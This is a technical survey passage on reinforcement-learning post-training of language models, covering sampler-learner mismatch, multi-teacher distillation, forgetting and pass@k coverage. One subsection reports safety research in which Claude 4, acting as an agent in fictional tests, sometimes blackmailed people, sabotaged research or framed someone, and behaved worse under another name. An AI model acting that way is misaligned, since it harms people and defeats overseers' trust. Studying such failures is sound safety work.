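Other rules depend on how far the learner has moved from the sampler. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) masks an answer, so that it adds nothing to the gradient, if its advantage is negative and the KL divergence between sampler and learner is large. Like TOPR, this rule reduces the influence only of bad answers. DeepSeek takes the sampler's probabilities from the generation software, so the divergence includes engine mismatch as well as lag. DeepSeek observed that the mask stabilised some training set-ups that were otherwise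 unstable, which does not show that every run needs it.

Zhipu masked individual tokens, whether the advantage was positive or negative. In its reasoning stage, which it describes as entirely on-policy, it masked tokens whose probabilities in the two engines differed by more than a factor of two. In the asynchronous stage for agent tasks, it compared the learner's probability with the one recorded during sampling and masked tokens whose ratio fell outside a fixed range. This ratio combines engine mismatch and lag. To separate them, Zhipu would have had to keep every version of the weights that contributed to an answer, which it considered infeasible.

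### Making the learner repeat the sampler's choices

In mixture-of-experts models, *routing replay* makes the learner send each token through the same sub-networks, or experts, as the sampler did. Reflection and NVIDIA use it, and *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) also makes sampling and training follow the same expert paths. At NVIDIA, routing replay and a more precise 32-bit output layer together reduced the KL error between the sampling and training engines by more than a factor of ten, but this combined figure does not show how much each change contributed.

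Replay can also distort the gradient. *Router Drift Control* (2026) points out that after some updates the learner might choose different experts for the same token, so replay can compute a gradient for a route the learner would no longer take. Its alternative keeps the learner's own routing and filters out answers for which the routing has changed a lot. Combining this method with capped token weights improved stability and validation scores.

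Sampling settings can create a mismatch even if the two engines agree perfectly. Reflection used *nucleus sampling*, which keeps only the most likely tokens at each step, in this case enough to cover 99% of the probability. Over a long rollout, plain sampling would give the model many chances to pick a very unlikely token and ruin a tool call. But dropping the unlikely tokens raises the probability of all the others. If the remaining tokens covered exactly 99% every time, and the learner used its full distribution, each token would have a ratio of 0.99. A 1,000-token answer would have an importance weight of about 0.00004, even with identical model weights.

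Reflection therefore records which tokens the sampler could choose from at each step and rescales the learner's probabilities over the same set, a method it adopted from DeepSeek-V3.2. The disadvantage is that the learner gets no direct signal about the excluded tokens. The sampler cannot produce a solution that needs a token excluded at that step.

With these measures in place, the median KL divergence between sampler and learner was 0.00022 per token. Immediately after a restart, when the samplers had the current weights, it was 0.000087, so some engine mismatch remained. For small differences, the chi-square divergence is about twice the KL divergence. If the KL divergence were 0.00022 at every token, the effective sample size for answers of 10,000 tokens would be only about 1% of the batch. Exact whole-answer weights would therefore be impractical even in a run this closely matched. Training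 was nevertheless stable, and scores on separate benchmarks rose steadily, which shows that an average lag of five versions can work at this scale.

Zhipu traced one failure in training GLM-5 to the operation that selects, for each new token, the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens to read. The fast routines for this selection did not always give the same result for the same input, and with them performance dropped drastically after only a few steps of reinforcement learning. Recording all the selections would have taken too much storage, so Zhipu switched to a slightly slower routine that always gives the same result. Zhipu gives no scores, but it compared several routines for the same operation, which is better evidence of a cause than most reports offer.

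Zhipu also found it critical to pass the sampled tokens themselves to the learner. If the learner receives only the text and splits it into tokens again, the boundaries may change, and the software may assign rewards to tokens the sampler never chose.

### One student with several teachers

In several models released in 2026, reinforcement learning is no longer the last main stage of training. The developer first fine-tunes a starting model, then trains copies of it separately, mostly with reinforcement learning, to specialise in areas such as maths, coding or conversation. Finally, a single student model answers prompts from all these areas, and the specialist for each area supplies token probabilities as the training signal. Lambert traces this method, called *multi-teacher on-policy distillation*, to Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it entirely replaced the stage in which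 DeepSeek's previous model learned different kinds of task together by reinforcement learning.

Separate training avoids two problems. NVIDIA explains in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) that when one run covers many kinds of task, each kind contributes only a few samples to a batch, which weakens its signal. Zhipu trained for one objective after another and found that later stages could erode earlier skills, so it added a final stage in which checkpoints from the earlier stages taught the finished model.

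*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with twelve specialist teachers. It gives compounding errors as the main reason for sampling from the student rather than fine-tuning it on text from the teachers, and argues that the problem is most apparent in a model that has to work in every domain.

Sampling from the student also gives a signal at every token. In NVIDIA's version, a token's advantage is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's. If the student gives a token 40% and the teacher gives it 80%, the advantage is about +0.69. If the teacher gives it only 10%, the advantage is about −1.39. The method doesn't need a checker to grade the answer or a group of answers to compute a baseline. *Motif 3* (2026) used seven teachers, switched off grading and drew one answer per prompt.

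On-policy distillation often uses samples from a slightly older version of the student. For Nemotron 3.5 Super, the student's answers could be one update old, and NVIDIA masked tokens with importance weights outside the range from 0.2 to 5. NVIDIA acknowledges in its report that token weights do not correct for the older text before each token. Reflection compares the teacher's and the current student's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so it needs no importance weight for the sampled token, but the preceding text can still come from an older student.

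Developers disagree about whether to use the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary or only for the sampled token. Reflection found that the two took about as long, and the Solar developers prefer the whole vocabulary because it removes the noise from sampling a single token. In preliminary tests for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA found no benefit from using the whole vocabulary, and scores on some agent benchmarks were consistently lower. NVIDIA suspects that a teacher's full distribution is unreliable on text that the teacher would rarely generate. Liu and colleagues' theory supports using the whole vocabulary, but it does not cover a teacher whose predictions get worse on unfamiliar text.

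### How much the student learns from its teachers

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports scores before and after two rounds of distillation from more than ten teachers. The last column shows how much distillation closed the gap between the student and the specialist.

| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
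| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| Web research (BrowseComp) | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| Competitive programming (LiveCodeBench) | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

NVIDIA attributes the small gains at the bottom to a coverage problem. The reasoning teacher had been trained on a large set of solutions from another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but the student had not. If the student rarely attempts that kind of reasoning, the teacher can rarely reinforce it.

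One of the few published ablations supports part of this account. NVIDIA ran distillation with and without a warm-up, a short round of supervised fine-tuning on data from the teachers' own training. The warm-up raised the final score from 35.3 to 46.7 on GDPval, a benchmark of office work, and from 33.0 to 44.4 on BrowseComp. It made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam (26.3 and 26.7). On the two agent benchmarks, most of the improvement depended on first training on text the student did not generate. The comparison does not include the student's scores between the warm-up and distillation, so the fine-tuning itself may account for some of the gain.

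Reflection also began with supervised fine-tuning, partly on answers from its two teachers. The fine-tuned student did not match both teachers, and distillation on its own samples closed most of the remaining gap. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, the final student scored 67.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder software benchmark, compared with 62.2% for its teacher. On another, DeepSWE, the student scored 40.2% and the teacher 43.4%.

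While distilling teacher models into Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA saw some benchmark scores peak within a few steps and then fall. It therefore distilled the fast-improving skills first, for 30 steps, and then concentrated on the slower ones for another 40. In the second stage, it also replaced each teacher with a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. This keeps a token's advantage from falling below log 0.8, or about −0.22, however low a probability the teacher assigns to the token.

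Although this recipe is widely used, the student may not have to generate the samples. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which carefully tuned distillation on off-policy text matched the on-policy version, and simply merging the specialists' weights recovered most of the gains. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists that share a base model by solving a least-squares problem for each layer, using a few hundred answers from each specialist. The combined model was more accurate on average than either of its two teachers, without any training on samples from the student.

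## Experiments on forgetting and transfer beyond the sampled tasks

A training run samples answers only to its own prompts, but each update changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. Scores on other tasks can therefore fall, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Zhipu saw this when later training stages weakened earlier skills. A behaviour learned on the training prompts may also fail to appear on other prompts. Both problems can depend on the sampler, but also on the learning rate, the loss and the choice of prompts.

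### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, chemistry questions and tool use. The researchers trained some models using GRPO with no KL penalty, and others using supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts, with correct answers from DeepSeek R1 for maths and GPT-4o for chemistry. They measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks. In a fourth experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot model to pick up a can and tested whether it could still open and close drawers.

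More training on a new task usually means more forgetting, so the experiment compared the best trade-offs that GRPO and supervised fine-tuning reached across dozens of models trained with different settings. With GRPO, scores on the old tasks hardly changed as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning, gains on the new task came with large losses on the old ones, most of all in maths.

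In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) found the same gap in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The answers for supervised training came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the results for the two largest models in percentage points. The loss is averaged over the other tasks, and a negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and training task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
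|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Some of these losses may be superficial, since a model that answers in the wrong format also scores badly. After fine-tuning on Countdown, Llama 8B's win rate in a conversation test fell from 41.6% to zero. To measure changes beyond answer format, Shenfeld and colleagues compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with those of the starting model. The similarity score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had also changed the internal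 representations more.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on KL(π₀ ‖ π) averaged over prompts from the new task, where π₀ is the starting model. A developer can measure this divergence without any data from the old tasks.

They tested the idea on an image network small enough to train hundreds of times. It first learned to label clothes and to label handwritten digits as even or odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image, so many policies could score perfectly. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured what it forgot about the clothes. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used. The size of the change in the weights explained at most 58%. In the language models, the KL curve explained 71%.

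Supervised fine-tuning caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when it used digit labels constructed to be always correct but otherwise as close as possible to the starting network's own choices. This is good evidence that the target distribution matters more than the algorithm, at least in the small network.

A simple example suggests why on-policy training should stay close to the starting model, π₀. Suppose π₀ solves a problem 30% of the time with method X and 10% with method Y, and otherwise fails. Of all the policies π that always succeed, the one with the smallest KL(π ‖ π₀) uses X 75% of the time and Y 25%. Its divergence is log(1/0.4), or about 0.92. A teacher that always uses Y also always succeeds, but its divergence is log(1/0.1), or about 2.30.

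Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradient training converges to the closest successful policy if, among other conditions, each step fits the reweighted distribution almost completely. Real updates are much smaller. In the example, a tabular policy trained with tiny REINFORCE steps to 99% accuracy uses X about 95% of the time and Y about 4%, because the probability of the more common method grows faster. Its divergence is about 1.02, above the minimum but far below the teacher's.

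Other experiments found a weaker link between distance and forgetting. Across Chen and colleagues' models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. After GRPO on Countdown, Llama 1B had a KL divergence of 70.6 from its starting point and had forgotten nothing. After fine-tuning on instructions, its divergence was 61.1 and it had lost 26.2 points. Divergences from different tasks are hard to compare, and Shenfeld and colleagues' rule is about models trained on the same task. But even within a task, models with smaller divergences sometimes forgot more, as happened with two fine-tuned versions of Llama 1B on MMLU.

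Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, compared several methods on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on GSM8K. The paper measures drift as a distance between the wording of the model's partial answers before and after training.

| Training | GSM8K | Drift | Old scores retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.8% | – | – |
| Mild fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.0096 | 100% |
| Aggressive fine-tuning | 42.0% | 0.0109 | 83% |
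| On-policy distillation from the aggressive model | 46.6% | 0.0109 | 95% |
| On-policy reinforcement learning | 47.2% | 0.0110 | 99% |

The last three models drifted equally far but forgot very different amounts. This does not refute the KL rule, because the drift measure compares only wording. The distilled student also beat its teacher on every test. According to Nie, the student took local guidance from the teacher without visiting the situations that the teacher handled badly. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from one small model and one training task. The mild fine-tuning result may matter more, because it shows that training on stored answers can improve a model without noticeable forgetting.

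### Fresh samples or something else

GRPO differs from supervised fine-tuning in more than the sampler. It also trains on wrong answers, and it scales each update by the advantage. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the use of wrong answers from the source of the samples by comparing four methods on the chemistry task:

| Source of the answers | Correct answers only | Correct and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
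| The current learner | REINFORCE with rewards of 1 and 0 | GRPO |
| Other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO, a relative of DPO |

The two on-policy methods behaved alike, and SimPO behaved like supervised fine-tuning. At the same accuracy, models trained with the on-policy methods had much smaller KL divergences from the starting model. Negative examples therefore do not explain why reinforcement learning forgets less. Chen and colleagues also removed GRPO's KL penalty, which made little difference except for Llama models trained on instructions. Plain REINFORCE usually learned less than GRPO but forgot a similarly small amount.

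In this comparison, the off-policy answers also came from different models. Chen and colleagues came closer to isolating the age of the samples by fine-tuning Qwen models on correct answers from three sources. When the answers came from the 70-billion-parameter model or from the learner's own starting version, the learner forgot a lot. When the current learner generated new answers at the start of each epoch (one pass over the prompts), it matched or beat the accuracy of ordinary fine-tuning with little or no forgetting. An epoch probably took more than a hundred updates, so training on fairly old samples can apparently still preserve other abilities. But the models with fixed answers trained on each answer twice, and the refreshed version only once, so repetition may account for part of the difference.

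They explain the benefit with a simulation in which the target distribution has two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. The learner's distribution also starts with two peaks, one near the old target peak and one some distance from the new one. Supervised training corresponds to minimising forward KL on samples from the new peak, and reinforcement learning to minimising reverse KL on the learner's own samples. With forward KL, the learner had lost 0.12 of its overlap with the old peak by the time it had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new one (out of a maximum of 1). Reverse KL moved the learner's second peak to the new target peak and left its first almost unchanged.

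The result depends on the setup. If the learner can form only one peak, reverse KL forgets slightly more than forward KL (0.70 against 0.64). Reverse KL also starts to forget when the new peak is further away. Three-quarters of the reverse-KL learner's samples initially come from the old peak, so it keeps getting feedback about old knowledge, while the forward-KL learner gets none. A real run that trains only on new prompts doesn't get this feedback either.

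### When a model's own answers damage it

Llama 1B lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it trained on its own correct answers to MMLU questions. This is surprising because, with enough samples, the starting model's correct answers follow exactly the distribution that Shenfeld and colleagues' theory recommends, which is the closest one to the starting model that is always correct. Yet the trained model ended up far from the starting model that generated its data, with a KL divergence of 39.3, against 4.1 after GRPO.

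In *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from the company Thinking Machines, Lu (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own answers without selecting the good ones. The model became worse at following instructions at every practical learning rate, even though the average update is zero at the start and so should have left the model unchanged.

Lu suggests that this may happen because each batch differs slightly from the model's real distribution, so training on it moves the model a little. The stored answers are then off-policy, and the errors accumulate. However, maximum likelihood should also pull the model back towards the sampler, as it did in the rollout replay experiments. Those experiments used large batches, which are less noisy, and did not test for forgetting. If noise is the cause, the size of each step should matter a great deal.

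### Changing the sampler and the learning rate separately

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested this with distillation, where the training text can come from either the teacher or the student while everything else stays the same. They trained 8-billion-parameter Llama teachers on medical questions, science questions and Countdown, and distilled each into a 1-billion-parameter student for 150 updates. At each position, the loss compared the two models' probabilities over the whole vocabulary. They varied the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate, with three runs per combination.

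| Learning rate | Change on seven unrelated benchmarks | Weights that barely changed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | At most 1.3 points | 85–90% |
| 0.00005 | Drops of 11.2 to 14.0 points | 52–60% |

The source of the text made little difference to either column. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, training on the teacher's text caused slightly less forgetting than training on the student's in nearly every comparison. The best average accuracy on the new tasks was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's.

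Accuracy depended more on the loss. With forward KL, it was between 71% and 73% for either source of text and either learning rate. With reverse KL, it ranged from 35% to 72%. The gradients help to explain this, because reverse KL hardly corrects a student that rarely gives the right token. For example, if the student gives a token a probability of 0.1%, the teacher gives it 50%, and there is only one alternative, forward KL pushes the token's logit up in proportion to the difference, 0.499. Reverse KL's push is weighted by the student's own probability, so it is only about 0.007.

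Piskorz and colleagues also sampled text from mixtures of the two models. At the lower learning rate, accuracy on Countdown with forward KL varied by only 5.2 points across the mixtures, while accuracy with reverse KL was much higher when the text was closer to the student's own.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments that favour on-policy data compare reinforcement learning with supervised training, or fresh answers with stored ones. Piskorz and colleagues compare two versions of distillation. Their comparison isolates the effect of the sampler better, because switching from supervised fine-tuning to GRPO also changes the loss and the amount of feedback per answer. But their experiments cover a narrower case, in which a teacher from the same model family supplies its full probabilities at every position.

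Shenfeld and colleagues tried five learning rates for each method and compared the best trade-offs, so a badly chosen learning rate does not explain their result. Chen and colleagues also tried a lower rate for fine-tuning on the starting model's answers. The model forgot less, but it did not reach the same accuracy even after ten epochs. With forward KL, Piskorz and colleagues' student models reached full accuracy at the low rate, probably because the teacher's full distribution gives a much less noisy signal than a single sampled answer, so small steps are enough. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Piskorz and colleagues tested this explanation directly.

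If that is right, the results are compatible. On-policy sampling would help most when the learner has only whole answers to imitate, and less when it has a teacher's full probabilities and a low learning rate. On-policy text does not guarantee retention. Piskorz and colleagues' on-policy students forgot heavily at the higher learning rate.

Studies also disagree on whether *self-distillation* reduces forgetting. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the model learns from its own answers, with a copy of itself that can see a demonstration as the teacher. This method causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. *Denser ≠ Better* reports that another form of on-policy self-distillation sped up learning on the trained task but did not prevent forgetting, and could collapse on unfamiliar tasks.

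None of these experiments measures how ordinary policy lag affects forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues did not study online training with outdated samples, and the nearest substitute is the experiment in *Retaining by Doing* that refreshes samples once per epoch.

### Sampling the prompts where a skill was lost

A developer can also repair forgetting by sampling prompts that require the lost skill. Lu wanted an assistant that knew Thinking Machines' internal documents and could still follow instructions. After fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on the documents, Lu had the model answer general chat prompts and used the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher.

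| Qwen3-8B | Questions about the documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18% | 85% |
| Fine-tuned on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Fine-tuned on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost ability without losing any knowledge. The chat answers in the third row came from Qwen3-8B itself, and Lu found that they preserved chat ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. That comparison changes only which model wrote the answers, so it is further evidence for training on data close to what the learner would produce. But all the chat data covered the skill Lu wanted to keep, so the experiment does not show that on-policy training on the documents alone would have protected it.

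### Transfer to other problems

Training on a narrow set of prompts can transfer widely. Lu took a Qwen3-8B-Base model that had learned maths through reinforcement learning and distilled it back into the original base model, using a single calculus problem. After 20 updates with 256 answers each, the student nearly matched its teacher on AIME 2024. As in the replay experiment with 16 rollouts, most of the gain probably came from abilities the model already had.

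Lu's main maths experiment began with a Qwen3-8B-Base model that scored 60% on AIME 2024 after fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 updates. Lu estimates that reaching 70% with more fine-tuning would have taken about 2 million prompts and at least nine times as much computation.

In one test, Piskorz and colleagues took students trained on Countdown puzzles with three numbers and gave them harder puzzles with four. Students trained on more on-policy text, closer to their own, did 10–15% better, with either KL direction. But after 300 further steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, the best models were ones that had trained on the teacher's text and started near 0%.

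The answers in these tasks were short, averaging around 100 tokens. When the task was to write maths solutions of about 600 tokens, on-policy distillation with reverse KL had the highest accuracy, though with only one run per method. This is the result one would expect if errors compound with length.

A student can also learn things that nobody meant to teach. Piskorz and colleagues instructed the teacher to reason in Spanish. Students switched almost completely to Spanish in every set-up except on-policy distillation with reverse KL, where they mostly kept to English. A likely reason is that the teacher still gives English words a reasonable probability when continuing a student's English text.

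### Transfer of trained behaviour

Safety training needs to produce good behaviour in situations that it did not include. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes a case where it failed to do so. Claude 4's training for harmless behaviour consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. When tested as an agent in fictional scenarios, the model sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

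They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets and measured how often it did one of these things.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, ordinary good answers | 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the test, answers with ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

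Models trained on the last two datasets did equally well on this test, but only the ethical advice data improved results on a separate automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour. The other dataset consisted of dilemmas like those in the test. In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so the model had to apply what it learned to a very different situation.

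This comparison changes both the prompts and the content of the answers, so it provides little evidence about the sampler's effect. Two other comparisons provide better evidence. To get the answers with ethical reasoning, Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude extra instructions about its values while it wrote, then removed them before training. The dilemmas were of the same kind and the model avoided the harmful action in both datasets, but the rate fell to 3% with the answers written under these instructions and to 15% with the others. For the advice data, Claude also rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no training. In both cases, the better training data was less like what the model would have written unprompted. Training on data close to the learner's own output may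 help to preserve old behaviour, but it is a disadvantage when the learner's usual answers lack what a developer wants to teach.

Other changes to the training added no new answers to the test's dilemmas. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Adding descriptions of tools to the prompts in harmlessness training also helped a little, even though the tools were useless for the task.

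Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less optimistic about Anthropic's methods in general, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only a narrow range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues found an example in a test of research sabotage, where Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

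## Measurements: does training reach answers the starting model did not sample?

The replay and distillation experiments suggested that the starting models already had much of the ability that reinforcement learning seemed to add. A more direct test is to sample many answers to each problem from the model before and after training, and compare pass@k as k grows. The trained model should lead at k = 1 but lose that lead at large k if training only makes existing answers more frequent, and should keep it if training makes new answers available.

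### How the comparison works

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator. They draw n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and estimate pass@k for any k up to n as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of these choices that contain no correct answer. With one correct answer in ten and k = 5, 126 of the 252 possible choices miss it, so the estimate is 50%. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k would give 41%, and this shortcut is too low on average. When k equals n, there is only one possible choice, so each problem counts as either solved or unsolved. The right-hand end of the curve, which usually matters most in this debate, can therefore change because of a single lucky answer.

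Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of six problems and a 1% chance of solving each of four others. Training raises the chance to 80% for each of the first six and to 10% for one of the other four, but lowers it to zero for the remaining three.

| k | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 49% |
| 16 | 64% | 68% |
| 64 | 79% | 70% |
| 256 | 97% | 70% |

The curves cross between k = 16 and k = 32. Training helped with seven problems and made three unsolvable, which the averages do not show.

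### Evidence that training mostly sharpens

Yue and colleagues compared publicly released models trained with reinforcement learning to their starting models. For maths, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, and drew between 128 and 1,024 answers per problem. With one answer per problem (k = 1), the trained models scored higher, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva maths problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. Programming and visual reasoning tests gave similar results.

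The 7-billion-parameter starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the starting model had also solved.

To see how this changes during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems. The table gives results on 821 similar problems they held back and on MATH-500.

| Training steps | Held-back problems: pass@1 | pass@256 | MATH-500: pass@1 | pass@256 |
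|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

The first 150 steps brought most of the improvement in pass@1 while barely lowering pass@256. On the held-out problems, the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by about 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. Over those 300 steps, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, so the model was increasingly learning those particular problems. The loss of coverage in this run came mostly from training too long on a small set.

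Six algorithms reached a pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-out problems, and three of them finished slightly above the starting model's 69.1%. These figures better fit the claim that training adds little at large k than the stronger claim that it always narrows what a model can solve.

Lower entropy explains only part of the narrowing. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the starting model's, pass@k improved slightly but remained lower than the starting model's. Drawing 32 answers per training prompt instead of 8 gave a higher pass@128, but that run was also shorter, which could explain the difference. A model distilled on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger sampler, had a higher pass@k than its starting model at every k.

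Wu and colleagues compared the models on each problem so that they could count gains and losses separately. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each maths problem and up to 2,048 to each question on science, coding, logic and facts. The table shows how many problems both models solved at least once, how many only the trained model solved, and how many only the starting model solved.

| Trained model | Both | Gained | Lost |
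|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 |
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 |

Some gains and losses would appear even if training had changed nothing. If a model solves a problem once in 8,192 attempts on average, there is a 37% chance that 8,192 attempts contain no correct answer. If we sampled the same model twice, some problems would therefore be solved only the first time (losses) and about as many only the second time (gains). For the first version of ProRL, losses outnumber gains by more than four to one, too large an imbalance to be due to chance. The Phi-4 figures are consistent with no change.

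Gains can also be temporary. Wu and colleagues tracked a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model over 300 steps of DAPO training. On AIME 2025, the number of problems it solved within 256 attempts rose from 21 to 22, then fell to 20. On a larger set of olympiad problems, the share it solved within 256 attempts fell from 88.0% to 79.7%.

### Agents and a small replication

Most of this evidence comes from maths and code, which are common in pre-training data. Tool use over several turns is much less common in that data, so post-training might add more to it. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three tool-use benchmarks with 14 pairs of models, each a base model and its developer's post-trained version. The base models ran with a simple system prompt and a lenient parser for tool calls, which raised the average pass@32 of eight of them from 15% to 49%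 on one benchmark.

On WebShop, the online shopping task, post-training Gemma 4 31B raised the share of tasks it solved in all 128 attempts from zero to 26%, but lowered the share it solved at least once from 88% to 56%. The base model overtook the post-trained one in the share solved at least once when each had about three attempts per task. The smallest Gemma base model had still not overtaken its post-trained version after 128 attempts.

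To summarise a whole curve in one number, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from extra attempts:

S(K) = average over k < K of [ pass@K − pass@k ] / (1 − pass@1)

The *sharpening tax* is the base model's S minus the post-trained model's. At K = 128, it was positive in 36 of the 42 combinations of model pair and benchmark. However, a positive tax does not prove that coverage fell. For example, if a second sample raises the base model's pass rate from 10% to 19% and the trained model's from 60% to 62%, their values of S at K = 2 are 0.10 and 0.05. The tax is positive even though the trained model is better with one sample and with two. The two models' pass@k curves also crossed in most settings, which is stronger evidence that coverage fell.

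The developers have not published their full training recipes, so supervised fine-tuning or preference training may have caused some of the loss. Oh and colleagues switched off the post-trained models' extended reasoning for the main comparison, although people often use these models with it on. In separate training runs, the researchers raised the sampling temperature on prompts that were hard for the model and lowered it on easy ones. This improved both pass@1 and coverage in two agent environments compared with a fixed temperature, so at least some of the loss depends on how the training answers are sampled.

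*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) also reports that 200 steps of training on maths raised Qwen3-14B's pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. The test had only 30 problems, so the fall in pass@64 is the difference between solving 20 and solving 19. It is more informative that the trained model solved none of the ten problems the starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result, but limits the conclusion to that setup.

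### Evidence that training can expand

ProRL, a 2025 NVIDIA recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, was a prominent counterexample. It combines GRPO with a wide range of tasks, a KL penalty, and periodic resets of the reference policy. Its developers argued that prolonged training lets the model solve some problems that the starting model fails even with extensive sampling.

Four of ProRL's authors also worked on Wu and colleagues' study, which retested the models. Overall, losses outnumbered gains, but the results on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, varied widely:

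- On a hard graph-colouring task, training raised pass@1 from 12% to 96%, but both models reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.
- On three tasks, including one with 20-vertex graphs, the trained model was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested.
- On a task about counting animals' legs, training raised pass@1 from 4% to 28%. With 1,024 attempts the starting model reached 40% and the trained one only 30%.

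Answer format complicates such comparisons because the checker often rejected the starting model's answers for their form, such as a palindrome with spaces between its letters. ProRL had been trained on Reasoning Gym and usually used the right format. ProRL still did better on the three tasks after Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and made the checker more lenient.

*KARL* (2026), a report from Databricks, makes a similar argument about search agents. Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air, which had already been post-trained, with OAPL, the regression method that tolerates old samples. One version learned to write reports from biomedical abstracts. Training had three rounds, each using answers from the model that the previous round had produced.

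The best score among k attempts, max@k, rose after each round at every k up to 16. By the end, the trained model's max@1 matched the starting model's max@8, and its max@2 exceeded the starting model's max@16. Pure sharpening would have left max@16 almost unchanged, so this is evidence of improvement beyond the starting model's usual range. But a report's score depends on how many of the expected facts it contains, so the best of two reports could become more complete on average without the model finding any fact that the starting model never found.

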